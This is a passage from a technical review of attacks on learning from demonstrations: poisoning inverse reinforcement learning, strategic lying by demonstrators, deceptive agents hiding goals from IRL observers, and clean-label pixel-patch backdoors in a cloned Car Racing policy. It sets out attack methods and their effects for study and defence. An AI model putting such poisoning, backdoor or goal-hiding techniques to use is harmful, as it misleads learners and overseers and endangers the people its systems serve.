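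Alipanah chose straight-line distance partly because it should encourage an attacker to make many small changes instead of a few obvious ones. The example shows that this depends on the reward weights, because the most harmful shift is proportional to them. When one feature has a much larger weight than the others, almost the whole shift falls on that feature. In the example that feature is collisions, which a developer would probably check first.

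### Learners that don't reproduce the average

The theorem depends on the learner matching the average features. Maximum entropy IRL does this through its own random policy, which takes better actions with higher probability. Alipanah describes a different final stage, in which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy to maximise the inferred reward, and that policy need not match the average features.

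In the two-route task, if the attacker always takes the eight-move route and p = 0.3, the average trip lengthens from 6.2 to 6.74 moves, so the theorem predicts a loss of 0.54 moves. But the inferred weight is still negative, at −0.27 per move, so a policy that maximises the inferred reward always takes the six-move route. It loses nothing, and its trips are slightly shorter than the honest demonstrators' average of 6.2 moves.

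Once p passes 0.44, the average exceeds seven moves and the inferred weight becomes positive. The policy then always takes the long route. At p = 0.5, it loses 1.8 moves compared with the honest trips, while p·ε·‖w*‖ is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.9. For this kind of learner, the formula therefore overestimates the damage from a small poisoned share and can underestimate the damage from a large one.

A student poster, Labbé's *Conflicting demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives weak evidence that switching also happens in larger tasks. Labbé mixed demonstrations from agents that had different goals but were not malicious, inferred a reward by maximum entropy IRL and trained a new policy to maximise it. Demonstrations of an easy goal could prevent the method from recovering the reward for a harder one.

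### Damage in CliffWorld and Four Rooms

Alipanah tested the attack in two grid worlds. The CliffWorld task resembles the grid with the drop, but every trip lasts ten steps, even if it reaches the goal or the cliff. A step in the goal is worth +10, a step in the cliff −10 and any other step −1. Four Rooms is a larger grid with narrow passages between the rooms, and its trips last 50 steps. The goal is worth +1, a single hazardous cell −3 and any other cell −1.

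For each task, Alipanah generated 1,000 expert and 1,000 malicious trajectories and mixed them in datasets of 1,000 trajectories each, so malicious trajectories replaced expert ones. The expert usually chose good actions but sometimes made mistakes, in line with the maximum entropy model. Alipanah then inferred a reward from each dataset, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's return under the true reward. The results are averages over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

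Comparing the results with the bound requires the length of w*. The documentation for the experiment's code, CL2-UWaterloo's *Adversarial Attacks on Maximum Entropy IRL*, describes the features as state visitation frequencies, so each cell is its own feature and its weight is its reward. ε then measures differences in the number of steps spent in each cell.

All trips in a task have the same length, so adding 1 to the reward of every cell raises all returns equally and leaves the losses unchanged. Ordinary cells then have a reward of 0, so the size of the grid doesn't affect the length of the weight vector. In CliffWorld the goal's reward becomes 11 and that of each of the five cliff cells becomes −9, so the vector's length is √(11² + 5 × 9²), or about 22.9. In Four Rooms the goal's reward becomes 2 and the hazard's becomes −2, so the length is √8, or about 2.83.

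The table compares p·ε·‖w*‖ with losses estimated from the plotted ranges of returns. The expert's return is about 16 in CliffWorld and about 0 in Four Rooms. At p = 1, all of the learner's demonstrations come from the attacker.

| Task | p | ε | Bound on the loss | Largest plotted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWorld | 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 | about 8 |
| CliffWorld | 1 | 1 | 22.9 | about 16 |
| CliffWorld | 1 | 5 | 115 | about 75 |
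| CliffWorld | 0.1 | 10 | 22.9 | about 10 |
| Four Rooms | 1 | 5 | 14.1 | about 14 |
| Four Rooms | 1 | 30 | 84.9 | about 80 |
| Four Rooms | 0.1 | 30 | 8.5 | about 8 |
| Four Rooms | 0.5 | 30 | 42.4 | about 40 |

None of these losses exceeds the bound. At smaller values of ε in Four Rooms, the plotted returns span slightly more than the bound for p = 1 (about 3.5 units against a bound of 2.8 at ε = 1, and about 8 against 7.1 at ε = 2.5). But this range includes the spread between runs, so the average losses may well be below the bound.

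In Four Rooms the attack is almost as harmful as the bound permits, because the attacker can wait in the hazard instead of the goal. With ε = 5, shifting about 3.5 steps of waiting per trip from the goal to the hazard adds 4 units of loss per step, or 14 in total. In CliffWorld the losses are about two thirds of the bound at most settings, probably because the attacker can't spread extra steps over five cliff cells without also passing through other cells.

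The losses also grow roughly in proportion to p, as the theorem predicts. In CliffWorld with ε = 10, they are about 10 units at p = 0.1, 25 at p = 0.25 and 55 at p = 0.5. This is surprising if the deployed policy simply maximised the inferred reward, because at p = 0.1 nine demonstrations in ten still head for the goal, and such a policy would probably have gone there too and lost little. The deployed policy probably chose its actions partly at random. The imitation software library, which Alipanah used, can supply such a policy directly, and its tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* evaluates that policy instead of training a new one. If Alipanah deployed a partly random policy, the experiments confirm the theorem for learners that match features, but provide little evidence about learners that maximise the inferred reward.

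Alipanah attributes the milder results in Four Rooms to its larger state space, longer trips and smaller penalties, and suggests that complexity is a partial defence. But the size of the rewards alone seems enough to explain the difference. For the same p and ε, the bound is eight times higher in CliffWorld, and it does not depend on the number of cells. A large building where one mistake carries a very large penalty could be as vulnerable as CliffWorld.

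### The trade-off between similarity and harm

*Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a poster on the CliffWorld experiments, reports as its main finding that the return falls by about 10 units when 10% of the demonstrations are malicious. It doesn't give the ε for this figure, but the bound implies that ε was at least 4.4, because 0.1 × 4.4 × 22.9 is about 10. Moving three of a trip's ten steps from one cell into a cliff cell is a distance of only 4.2, so demonstrations this harmful don't look much like the expert's.

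The most extreme setting in CliffWorld, ε = 10, barely restricts the attacker. When the robot learned only from the attacker's demonstrations, its return fell to about −80, which is possible only if it spends about eight of its ten steps in the cliff.

A small ε prevents most of the damage. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the learner can lose at most 1.1 of its 16 units of return. Even when every demonstration came from the attacker, the return at this ε stayed at about 8, so poisoning half the demonstrations would lower the return by roughly 4 units. Alipanah and Pant likewise note that close imitation of the expert's features limits the harm when a large share of the demonstrations is poisoned. An attacker can compensate for a smaller ε only by controlling more of the data, since halving ε while doubling p leaves the bound unchanged.

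This protection exists only if someone enforces the similarity bound. Alipanah imposes it on the attacker to represent the need to avoid detection, but the learner in the experiments doesn't check anything. A developer enforcing it would need a trustworthy estimate of the expert's feature expectations and a separate average for each contributor, because averaging the whole dataset shrinks the attacker's shift to p times ε, or 0.1 steps per trip for p = 0.1 and ε = 1. Ordinary variation between honest demonstrators could easily be as large.

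The bound also applies to the attacker's average, not to each demonstration. Suppose the attacker in CliffWorld copies the expert in nine trips out of ten, and in the tenth walks into the cliff and stays there for nine steps. The distance from the expert's average is about 1. With p = 0.1, a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations would contain only ten such trips. A check of averages with ε = 1 would accept them, but someone who watched one of the ten would immediately see that something was wrong. Alipanah's description of the malicious data as statistically indistinguishable from the expert's is therefore true only in the sense that the average features are close.

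### What knowing the reward adds

Any behaviour that differs from the expert's is likely to earn less reward, even if no one designed it to. To separate deliberate harm from this effect, Alipanah compares the attack with a constrained random policy, which takes random actions but must keep its feature expectations within the same ε of the expert's. Constructing this policy requires the dynamics and the expert's average features, but not the reward.

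In CliffWorld, 10% malicious demonstrations reduced the return about as much as 50% random ones. The theorem implies that the attacker's demonstrations were about five times as far below the expert's return as the random ones. Elsewhere, Alipanah reports that malicious data did up to three times the damage of the same share of random data. The two figures are hard to reconcile if damage is proportional to p, and neither is reported with a value of ε. A cautious reading is that knowing the reward made the damage three to five times as large in the settings most favourable to the attacker.

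The malicious demonstrations' advantage over random ones grew with ε. At small values, neither policy could depart far from the expert, so both did little harm. At larger values, the damage from random demonstrations levelled off, because a policy can't become more random than choosing every action with equal probability, while the attacker kept finding worse behaviour. In Four Rooms, the malicious data was still more harmful than the random data, but by a smaller margin.

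The baseline doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowing the reward. A random policy may stay well within the permitted distance, whereas the attacker normally uses all of it, so some of the difference comes from the size of the departure from the expert's behaviour, not its direction. A fairer comparison would use policies at exactly distance ε that differ from the expert in arbitrary ways.

### Attacking without knowing the reward

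An outsider who contributes to a shared dataset would rarely know the designer's exact reward, but could run IRL on the clean demonstrations and estimate it. Suppose the estimated weights are ŵ. Ignoring the dynamics again, the attacker would shift the features by ε in the direction that looks worst under ŵ, and the learner's true loss would be

p · ε · ‖w*‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between ŵ and w*. Only the direction of the estimate matters. It makes no difference if all the weights are twice too large, which is one of the ambiguities that IRL can't resolve.

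The attack can also keep most of its effect when the attacker's estimate is quite inaccurate. If the delivery robot's attacker thinks a collision is only as bad as a missed parcel, and so uses (1, −1) instead of (1, −10), cos θ is 0.77 and the attack keeps 77% of its maximum effect. In Four Rooms, an attacker who recognises the goal but mistakes the hazard for an ordinary cell would keep 71%.

An estimate with the wrong sign is more serious for the attacker. Perfect demonstrations are compatible with a bonus for falling into the drop. An attacker who inferred this bonus would avoid the drop and could end up supplying good demonstrations. The expert's occasional mistakes reduce this risk because they carry information about the reward.

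The tutorial for the imitation library shows that a learner can reproduce an expert's behaviour well while inferring the wrong reward. In its version of CliffWorld, a wind blows the robot towards the top row with probability 0.3 at each step. A small neural network trained on ten expert trajectories led to a policy with an average return of 325.7, compared with 325.1 for the expert. Yet the inferred reward for cells just below the top row was almost as high as for the top row, because the wind would soon carry the robot up. An attacker with this estimate would know where the expert goes, but not which of those cells actually give high reward.

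The choice of features also matters. When the tutorial's reward was a weighted sum of the robot's two coordinates, which can't represent the true reward, the average return was only 116 even with clean demonstrations. An attacker who used these features would probably get a poor estimate. The theorem would also no longer apply to a learner that used them, because the true return would not be a weighted sum of the matched features.

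Two studies of other attacks suggest that estimates of this kind are good enough to be useful. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, attack systems that repeatedly choose one option from a list, such as a film to recommend, and learn from the response. The attacker sees the descriptions of the options and the system's choices, but not the rewards. The attacker regularly retrains a maximum entropy IRL model on recent choices to infer a reward function, then uses the model to make small changes to the descriptions. The attack reduced the targeted systems' reward by 2.8 times as much as earlier attacks did.

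*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the present problem because its attacker learns from demonstrations. The target is a robot controller trained to earn reward without breaking a safety rule that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour to learn a score that separates the states the expert visits from those an imitator visits, and to train a substitute for the controller. The attacker then uses both to alter the real controller's observations so that the controller breaks the rule.

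Fan and colleagues tested the attack on simulated cars and drones at 15 combinations of task and budget. In 12 of them, it caused more safety violations than every other attack with the same access, and in seven of those 12 it also did better than attacks that could use the controller's own estimates of reward and safety cost. But their attacker knew the reward for the task itself and could practise in a matching environment, so only the safety rule was hidden from it.

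Both studies show that an attacker can learn enough from observed behaviour to do harm, but neither poisons demonstrations, so they don't show that demonstrations designed from an estimated reward would mislead an IRL learner. Alipanah leaves the study of attackers who have less information to future work. The calculation with cos θ suggests that these attackers would keep most of their effectiveness, though not all of it, as long as they correctly identify what the expert is avoiding.

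### Other inverse reinforcement learners

Evidence on other IRL methods comes mainly from student projects. *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Koev, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, tested adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and its output provides the reward that trains the learner. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between this network and the learner, not to an attacker. Koev produced the malicious demonstrations by training an agent to maximise the negative of the true reward, without requiring it to resemble the expert.

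In LunarLander, the learner did well with 10% malicious demonstrations but failed to learn with 25% or 50%. This looks more like a threshold than the proportional decline in Alipanah's experiments. One would expect a threshold when a policy is trained to maximise an inferred reward, because a minority of bad demonstrations can leave the policy unaffected until they change which behaviour scores best.

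However, the results are noisy. When Koev mixed harmless demonstrations that approached the landing pad from the left and from the right, the final scores ranged from 180 to 274 with no clear relation to the proportions, compared with 264 for a learner trained without conflicting data. This variation could have hidden a moderate loss at 10% malicious data. In the accompanying student poster, Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone conclude that malicious demonstrations had a great impact even as a small portion of the data. This fits the results only if 25% counts as a small portion, because they also report that the learner with 10% malicious data matched the clean one.

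The poster also gives a reason to doubt that the equivalence theorem applies to this method. In one game, some demonstrators collected only gold and others only gems. A learner that matched the average would have sometimes collected each, but the trained agents went for only one. In a version of LunarLander where demonstrators differed in which engines they tried to spare, the learner seemed to average the two styles. It therefore appears to depend on the task whether adversarial IRL averages conflicting demonstrations or follows one group, and an attacker could not rely on the worst permitted demonstrations being the most effective.

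*Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (Alipanah, 2025) reports extending the attack to adversarial IRL and finding important vulnerabilities when the learner transfers its inferred reward to a new setting. The project page doesn't give the share of demonstrations poisoned, similarity bounds or measured losses, so it doesn't show whether adversarial IRL is more or less robust than maximum entropy IRL.

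## Demonstrators who distort their own behaviour

A legitimate demonstrator can mislead a learner without altering any files, by acting differently while being recorded. Researchers have studied two motives for this. The demonstrator may want a shared robot to favour them over its other users, or may want to hide a goal from an observer running IRL.

### Several people teaching one robot

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that works for several people at once. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise a combination of them, such as their sum. The people act first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts. A person's utility covers both phases:

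U = α · V(own demonstration) + (1 − α) · V(robot's later behaviour),

where V is the return under that person's own reward and α is the weight of the demonstration phase. If someone demonstrates for one day, the robot then works for 99 days, and every day counts equally, α is 0.01. Honest behaviour maximises the first term. Lying pays if it raises the second term by more than it lowers the first. Nobody in this game wants the robot to fail, so any harm falls on the other people it serves.

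### Why the incentive to lie is hard to remove

Fickinger and colleagues call the rule that turns demonstrations into robot behaviour a mechanism. A mechanism is straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so that nobody gains by adjusting to the others. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that voting systems rarely have this property. Fickinger and colleagues treat each demonstration as a vote and the robot's trajectory as the result. They conclude that if α is small enough, a deterministic mechanism is straightforward in only two cases:

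- The robot can choose between only two trajectories.
- One person alone decides which of the possible trajectories the robot follows.

With only two possible outcomes, a demonstrator can never gain by voting for the one they like less. If one demonstrator dictates the outcome, nobody else's demonstration has any effect. If the robot may also choose at random, it can mix these two kinds of mechanism. For example, it could pick one demonstrator at random and pursue only that person's reward. Nobody would gain by lying, but the robot would never choose a compromise.

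The condition on α matters because someone who cares enough about the demonstration phase will act honestly under any mechanism. The theorem also assumes that people may have any preferences. It proves that someone can gain by lying under some combinations of preferences, but it doesn't show how common those combinations are or how large the gain is.

### Computing a misleading demonstration

To show how a person could lie, Fickinger and colleagues use a robot that pools everyone's trajectories, infers one reward by maximum entropy IRL and trains a policy to maximise it. Since this kind of IRL matches the average feature counts of its data, a strategic demonstrator can work backwards from the average they want. Suppose two people give one trajectory each, the first person's feature counts are φ₁, and the second person wants the average to be μ, the feature expectations of the policy that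 is best for them. The second person should then aim for

φ₂ = 2μ − φ₁.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extend this to N people in a follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, where the target is Nμ minus the sum of everyone else's counts. Suppose each trip lasts 40 steps and the only feature is the number of steps spent in the kitchen. One person demonstrates 20 steps, and a second wants the robot to spend 24. An honest demonstration of 24 would give an average of 22, so the second person demonstrates 28 to get exactly 24. If nine other people had each demonstrated 20, the target would be 60 steps, which is impossible in a 40-step trip. The best available lie would be to spend all 40 steps in the kitchen, which would raise the average to 22, compared with 20.4 for an honest demonstration.

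A lie may also be costly for the person who acts it out. Fickinger and colleagues therefore use a quadratic program to find the occupancy measure that maximises

own return while demonstrating − λ · ‖demonstrated features − target‖²,

where λ sets the importance of the robot's later behaviour. The solution must obey the dynamics, as in the optimisation with a similarity bound, but nothing requires it to resemble anyone else's behaviour. A standard solver finishes in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection. The answer is only approximately the best lie, because a robot that maximises the inferred reward may not reproduce the average features.

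Fickinger and colleagues tested the program on a five-by-six grid with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. Each of two people supplied one trajectory, so the poisoned share p was 0.5 whenever the second person lied. The second person's reward weights were (0.9, 1, 0). When the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), the second person got the highest total utility by being honest. When the first person's weights were (0, 0, 1), the program found a misleading trajectory that gave the second person a higher total utility than honesty did.

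The difference makes sense if each feature marks a different kind of cell. A robot that pursued only the first partner's goal would still earn the second person 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. A robot that pursued only the other partner's goal would earn the second person nothing, so the second person has ten times as much to gain by influencing it. The experiment is small, with one grid and two partners, and the liar knows the partner's trajectory in advance.

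### The cost of lying as a budget

Limits such as the poisoned share and the similarity bound are external to the attacker. A strategic demonstrator is also limited by the reward they sacrifice with each false action. If each false action reduces their reward by at least Δ, and the robot's later behaviour can be worth at most G to them, they gain nothing by taking more than G/Δ false actions.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues use the reward a person loses by lying in a demonstration to avoid Gibbard's result. They give the demonstration a weight β relative to the robot's behaviour, equal to α/(1 − α), and consider rewards that are whole numbers no larger than M per step. They state that every mechanism is straightforward if β is greater than M. The argument works for one-step demonstrations, where a liar loses at least 1 and gains at most M. Over T steps, however, a liar could still lose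 only 1 while gaining up to T × M, so longer demonstrations need a higher threshold. In their gridworld, the strategic person became honest once β exceeded about 100, and the two people's total reward rose significantly. That threshold depends on the scale of the features, because the program weighs β against a squared distance instead of the robot's reward.

A smaller loss can still discourage many lies. Suppose three people vote on three options, a random draw breaks ties, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. If one of the others votes for a person's second choice and the other votes for their third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average. Voting for the second choice makes it win, so lying is better if that choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for one third of all possible preferences.

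Now suppose people vote by taking the option themselves and receive its value once (β = 1). Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying, so they stay honest. The share of preferences for which lying can help falls to one ninth. The original paper gives the reduction as one ninth, but a direct calculation and the follow-up both give two ninths.

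In the original paper's bandit mechanism, people make such choices repeatedly, taking turns controlling the robot. Each choice rewards the person who makes it, and the robot sees the choices but not the rewards. After each person has made T choices, the robot counts their most frequent choice as their vote and takes the option with the most votes. To change their vote, a person has to make false choices at least half the time. If their best option is worth 0.5 and the next 0.4, each false choice loses them at least 0.1, and the robot's action is worth at most 0.5 to them. With more than ten choices each, changing their vote would take more than five false choices and lose them more than they could gain, so this person has no reason to lie. The mechanism has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes.

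This guarantee assumes that the robot acts only once afterwards. If it acted 1,000 times, the same reasoning would require more than 10,000 choices per person. Gibbard's result applies when robots work for much longer than their teachers demonstrate, as they usually do.

Honest choices can also leave out useful information. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it because each prefers another option. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second mechanism that carries out a person's choice of an option only the first time they choose it, so people have a reason to choose options in their true order of preference. The robot then draws an option at random, favouring those that people ranked highly. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total grows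 no faster than √(M log M), where M is now the number of options.

The practical consequences of lying deter only people whose demonstrations matter to them. A taxi driver who wanted a navigation system to keep other traffic off a certain street would have to avoid that street on paid trips. The follow-up contrasts such cases with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and began repeating racist remarks within 24 hours. The pranksters tweeted anonymously and lost nothing by it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. A paid saboteur, or a volunteer whose demonstrations have no real consequences, also has almost nothing to lose.

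People who rate a system's outputs may also gain by misreporting their preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train large language models, raters compare pairs of outputs. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make one existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that if a method makes honesty the best strategy for each of k raters, it can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total reward across raters. Their method estimates a reward for each rater and takes the median, so exaggerating an already extreme preference has little effect. Under further assumptions about the data and the available policies, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

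### Hiding a reward from an observer

Other demonstrators do not want to teach the observer anything. *AI Deception* (2025) describes deceptive reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to behave misleadingly, as the dual problem of IRL. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified version in which the observer sees part of one path and guesses the destination from a known list. The observer considers a destination less likely the further the path departs from the best route to it.

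Liu, Yang and colleagues propose two ways for an agent to hide its true destination. An ambiguous agent considers only the moves that bring it closer to its goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer's probabilities for the possible destinations as even as possible. An irrational agent balances progress towards its goal against behaviour that makes sense for none of the destinations.

They scored each path by the probability of the most plausible false destination minus that of the true one, averaged along the path. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous agent −0.16, and the irrational agent −0.13 or −0.009, depending on how much weight it gave to irrationality. All the scores are negative, so on average the true destination still looked most likely. With the greater weight on irrationality, the irrational agent's paths were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest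 ones.

The deception also had some effect on 69 people who knew the agent might be hiding its destination. But after a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random even when the agent was honest, so deception did not cause all of their difficulty.

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, test their methods against full IRL. Their system chooses an occupancy measure x that maximises its return plus one of three terms, while still visiting its real goal states a minimum number of times:

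- Diversionary deception adds β Σ(x − x*)², where x* is the occupancy measure of the best honest policy. This rewards any departure from honest behaviour.
- Targeted deception subtracts β Σ(x − x_target)², which draws behaviour towards a pattern that suggests a chosen false goal.
- Equivocal deception subtracts β times the squared difference between visits to the real and decoy goals, so that both seem equally important.

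Here β is the weight on deception. Kim and colleagues simulated a network of five agents, some real and some decoys. The observer recorded 500 trajectories of 500 steps, used IRL to infer a reward, and attacked the agent that seemed most valuable. The table shows the results with one real agent and an observer using a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL.

| Deception | β | Attacks on the real agent, out of 100 | Return kept |
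|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 (all 100 hit the chosen decoy) | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 (the other 64 hit the chosen decoy) | 99.99% |

Two other IRL algorithms also drew false conclusions on average. Kim and colleagues also proved upper limits on the lost return, but these are loose. With two real agents and diversionary deception at β = 0.4, the limit is about 33%, while the measured loss was 0.93%.

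The deception reduced total reward only slightly, partly because each decoy's rewards were only 1% of the real agent's. If all five agents behaved alike, the four decoys together would earn about 4% of the total, so the system could change their behaviour while losing almost no reward. A single demonstrator has no decoys, so the long detours in the study by Liu, Yang and colleagues may be a better guide to what it would sacrifice to hide its goal. Giving deception more weight did not always help. With diversionary deception at β = 0.9, the observer identified the real agent in 42 runs out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing.

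A demonstrator can also aim to defeat behavioural cloning. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) proposes training a group of policies that perform well but produce a poor clone when someone copies the group. For example, if one policy always passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a clone that chooses between them again at every step may never get past. In simulations, the clones performed on average more than five times worse than the optimal policy.

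### What the demonstrator has to know

Of these methods, the one in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) requires the most knowledge. In the paper's example, an opponent tries to infer a radar's resource limit by sending interference, observing the radar's responses, and testing which limits are consistent with them. The radar breaks its limit by the smallest amount that makes the true limit pass this test only narrowly. Calculating that amount requires knowing which test the opponent uses.

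| Demonstrator | Knowledge needed | Cost of deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic teacher (Fickinger and colleagues) | the others' demonstrations, the features, the dynamics, and that the learner matches average features | reward lost while demonstrating |
| Agent hiding its destination (Liu, Yang and colleagues) | the destinations the observer considers, and the value of each action for reaching them | longer paths |
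| System with decoys (Kim and colleagues) | its own reward and dynamics | under 2% of return at the settings above |
| Radar (Pattanayak and colleagues) | the observer's test, and the objective the observer has set for it | exceeding its resource limit |

Kim and colleagues' system does not use the observer's algorithm in its calculations, but having some idea of how the observer will react makes it easier to choose a good β. Only the strategic teacher needs other people's demonstrations. A developer could withhold them until everyone has finished, although a teacher who knew the others well could still guess what they would demonstrate.

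### Telling a lie from an unusual preference

In the kitchen example, the liar who spends 28 steps there looks exactly like an honest person who wants the robot to spend 28. The same is true in general for maximum entropy IRL, because for any average feature counts strictly inside the range the environment allows, some set of reward weights makes the model reproduce them. The liar's average features therefore match those of an honest person with those weights. Statistical tests on trajectories may flag the behaviour as unusual, but they would also flag honest people with unusual preferences, and discarding those people's data would bias the robot against them.

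*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more broadly that nobody can infer a person's reward from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. The same actions could come from someone pursuing one goal competently, someone pursuing a different goal badly, or someone choosing actions to influence what the learner infers.

A learner can instead assume that the demonstrator may be deceiving it. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models a network defender and an attacker as opponents in a game where only the attacker knows its own goal. The defender chooses actions that account for the possibility that the attacker is masking that goal. In simulations, this worked better than existing multi-agent IRL methods, but the defender needs a list of possible goals and their probabilities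 in advance.

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated buyers who distort their choices to hide their preferences from a seller. Suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret the choices or ignore them. A robot that ignored suspect demonstrations in the same way would also miss what honest people were trying to teach it.

Learning the truth afterwards helps an observer more. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the observer predicted an agent's destination from roughly the first half of its path, then found out the true destination and updated its model. Over 400 episodes, the ambiguous strategy of Liu, Yang and colleagues stopped working. An agent that kept changing its strategy in response to the observer's predictions stayed deceptive for longer, but took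 slightly longer paths. A robot learning from demonstrations normally isn't told afterwards what each demonstrator really wanted.

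## Backdoors that leave the demonstrated actions unchanged

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a cloned policy without changing any of the demonstrated actions. In the clean-label attack that Kalra and colleagues tested in November 2025, the attacker picks a target action, finds images in which the expert took that action, and adds a small patch of pixels to some of them. A policy cloned from this data can learn to take the target action whenever the patch appears. After deployment, the attacker shows the patch when that action would be harmful.

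For example, every six-move demonstration in the grid with the drop ends with a correct move down into the goal. The attacker adds a mark to the image of that last move in some of the demonstrations. If the learner associates the mark with "down", the attacker can show the mark when the robot is above the drop, and the robot will fall in. A developer who checks the data against the dynamics will find nothing wrong, because every recorded action was correct and led to the recorded next state.

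An attacker who leaves the actions unchanged can only trigger actions that the expert demonstrated, and can't add the trigger to more images than the expert supplied for that action. If a driver never braked hard, the attacker has no images with which to teach the model to brake hard when the trigger appears.

### What the attacker must know and control

To poison the data, the attacker only needs to be able to edit the dataset. To use the backdoor later, they must be able to put the patch into the policy's input images. They need nothing more to show the patch at random moments, but the timed version that Kalra and colleagues tested also requires the policy's action probabilities at each step.

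To meet that requirement, the attacker needs real-time access between the camera and the policy, and someone with that access might not need a backdoor. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) attacked cloned policies by altering their observations, without poisoning the training data. The main advantage of a backdoor is that the attacker chooses the patch in advance instead of calculating a new disturbance for each policy.

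Kalra and colleagues suggest that a physical object could serve as the trigger, so the attacker would not need to break into the video feed. In their experiments, however, the patch always occupies the same corner of the image, while an object beside the road would move across the image as the car drove past. A sticker on the camera lens would match the experiments more closely.

### Poisoning a simulated racing driver

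The experiments use Car Racing, a simple top-down driving game. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the documentation for the current version, gives the rules. The driver loses 0.1 points per frame and earns a share of 1,000 points on the first visit to each track tile. A drive lasts at most 1,000 frames. The five actions are steering left, steering right, accelerating ("gas"), braking and doing nothing. The documentation warns players not to accelerate while turning, because the car is powerful and has rear-wheel drive. Triggering "gas" is therefore harmful in a bend, although it is harmless on a straight.

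Kalra and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent for a million steps and used its driving as the expert demonstrations. They added a 3×3-pixel red square to the top-left corner of some of the 96×96-pixel "gas" images, then trained a small convolutional network on the resulting dataset by behavioural cloning. They measured the network's ordinary driving score and its control rate, the share of patched images for which it chose "gas". For each level of poisoning, they trained five networks and ran ten drives with each.

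With 5% of the "gas" images patched, the control rate rose to about 100%, and it stayed there when more were patched. The patched images made up 2.31% of the dataset, so "gas" must account for about 46% of all recorded actions. If the patches were scattered at random, nearly every long demonstration would contain some, so the poisoned share p would be close to 1 and the edited share q only about 2%. A contributor who supplied 5% of the demonstrations could reach the same total by patching every "gas" image in them. Kalra and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor works as well when the patches are concentrated like this.

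The ordinary driving score stayed close to normal until 70% to 80% of the "gas" images carried the patch. Above that level it dropped sharply, and at 100% it collapsed. Kalra and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training, but a simpler explanation is that the training data then contain no examples of accelerating without a patch. The car starts each drive at rest, so a policy that accelerates only when the patch is present would never start moving.

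The same reasoning would explain why the score held up for so long. Suppose the expert accelerated in 80% of the frames on some stretch of track and did nothing in the other 20%. "Gas" remains the most common action in unpatched images until the attacker has patched three quarters of the "gas" images, at which point the unpatched ones also make up 20% of the frames. Beyond that, a policy that takes its most probable action would stop accelerating on that stretch. An attacker has no reason to patch nearly that many images, since 5% was already enough.

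### Why such a simple patch worked

Earlier results with photographs suggested that this attack would be much harder. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks to sort small images into ten classes, such as birds and dogs, and added a corner pattern only to correctly labelled images. Even when they patched 25% of the images in the target class, the trigger worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They argue that a network can recognise a bird from the picture itself, so training does little to make it link the pattern to the label "bird".

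To get around this, Tsipras and colleagues distorted the images slightly, making them harder to recognise, though people could still see that the labels were right. Patching 75 of these images, or 1.5% of a class, gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

Kalra and colleagues did not have to distort any images, and one likely reason is that an image of a road often doesn't determine what the driver did. On a straight stretch, an expert may accelerate in one frame and do nothing in the next, almost identical frame. If the expert accelerates in half of these frames, a network that ignores the patch can do no better than give "gas" a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the cloning loss for each "gas" image. The patch appears only on "gas" images, so a network that uses it can reduce this loss to almost zero.

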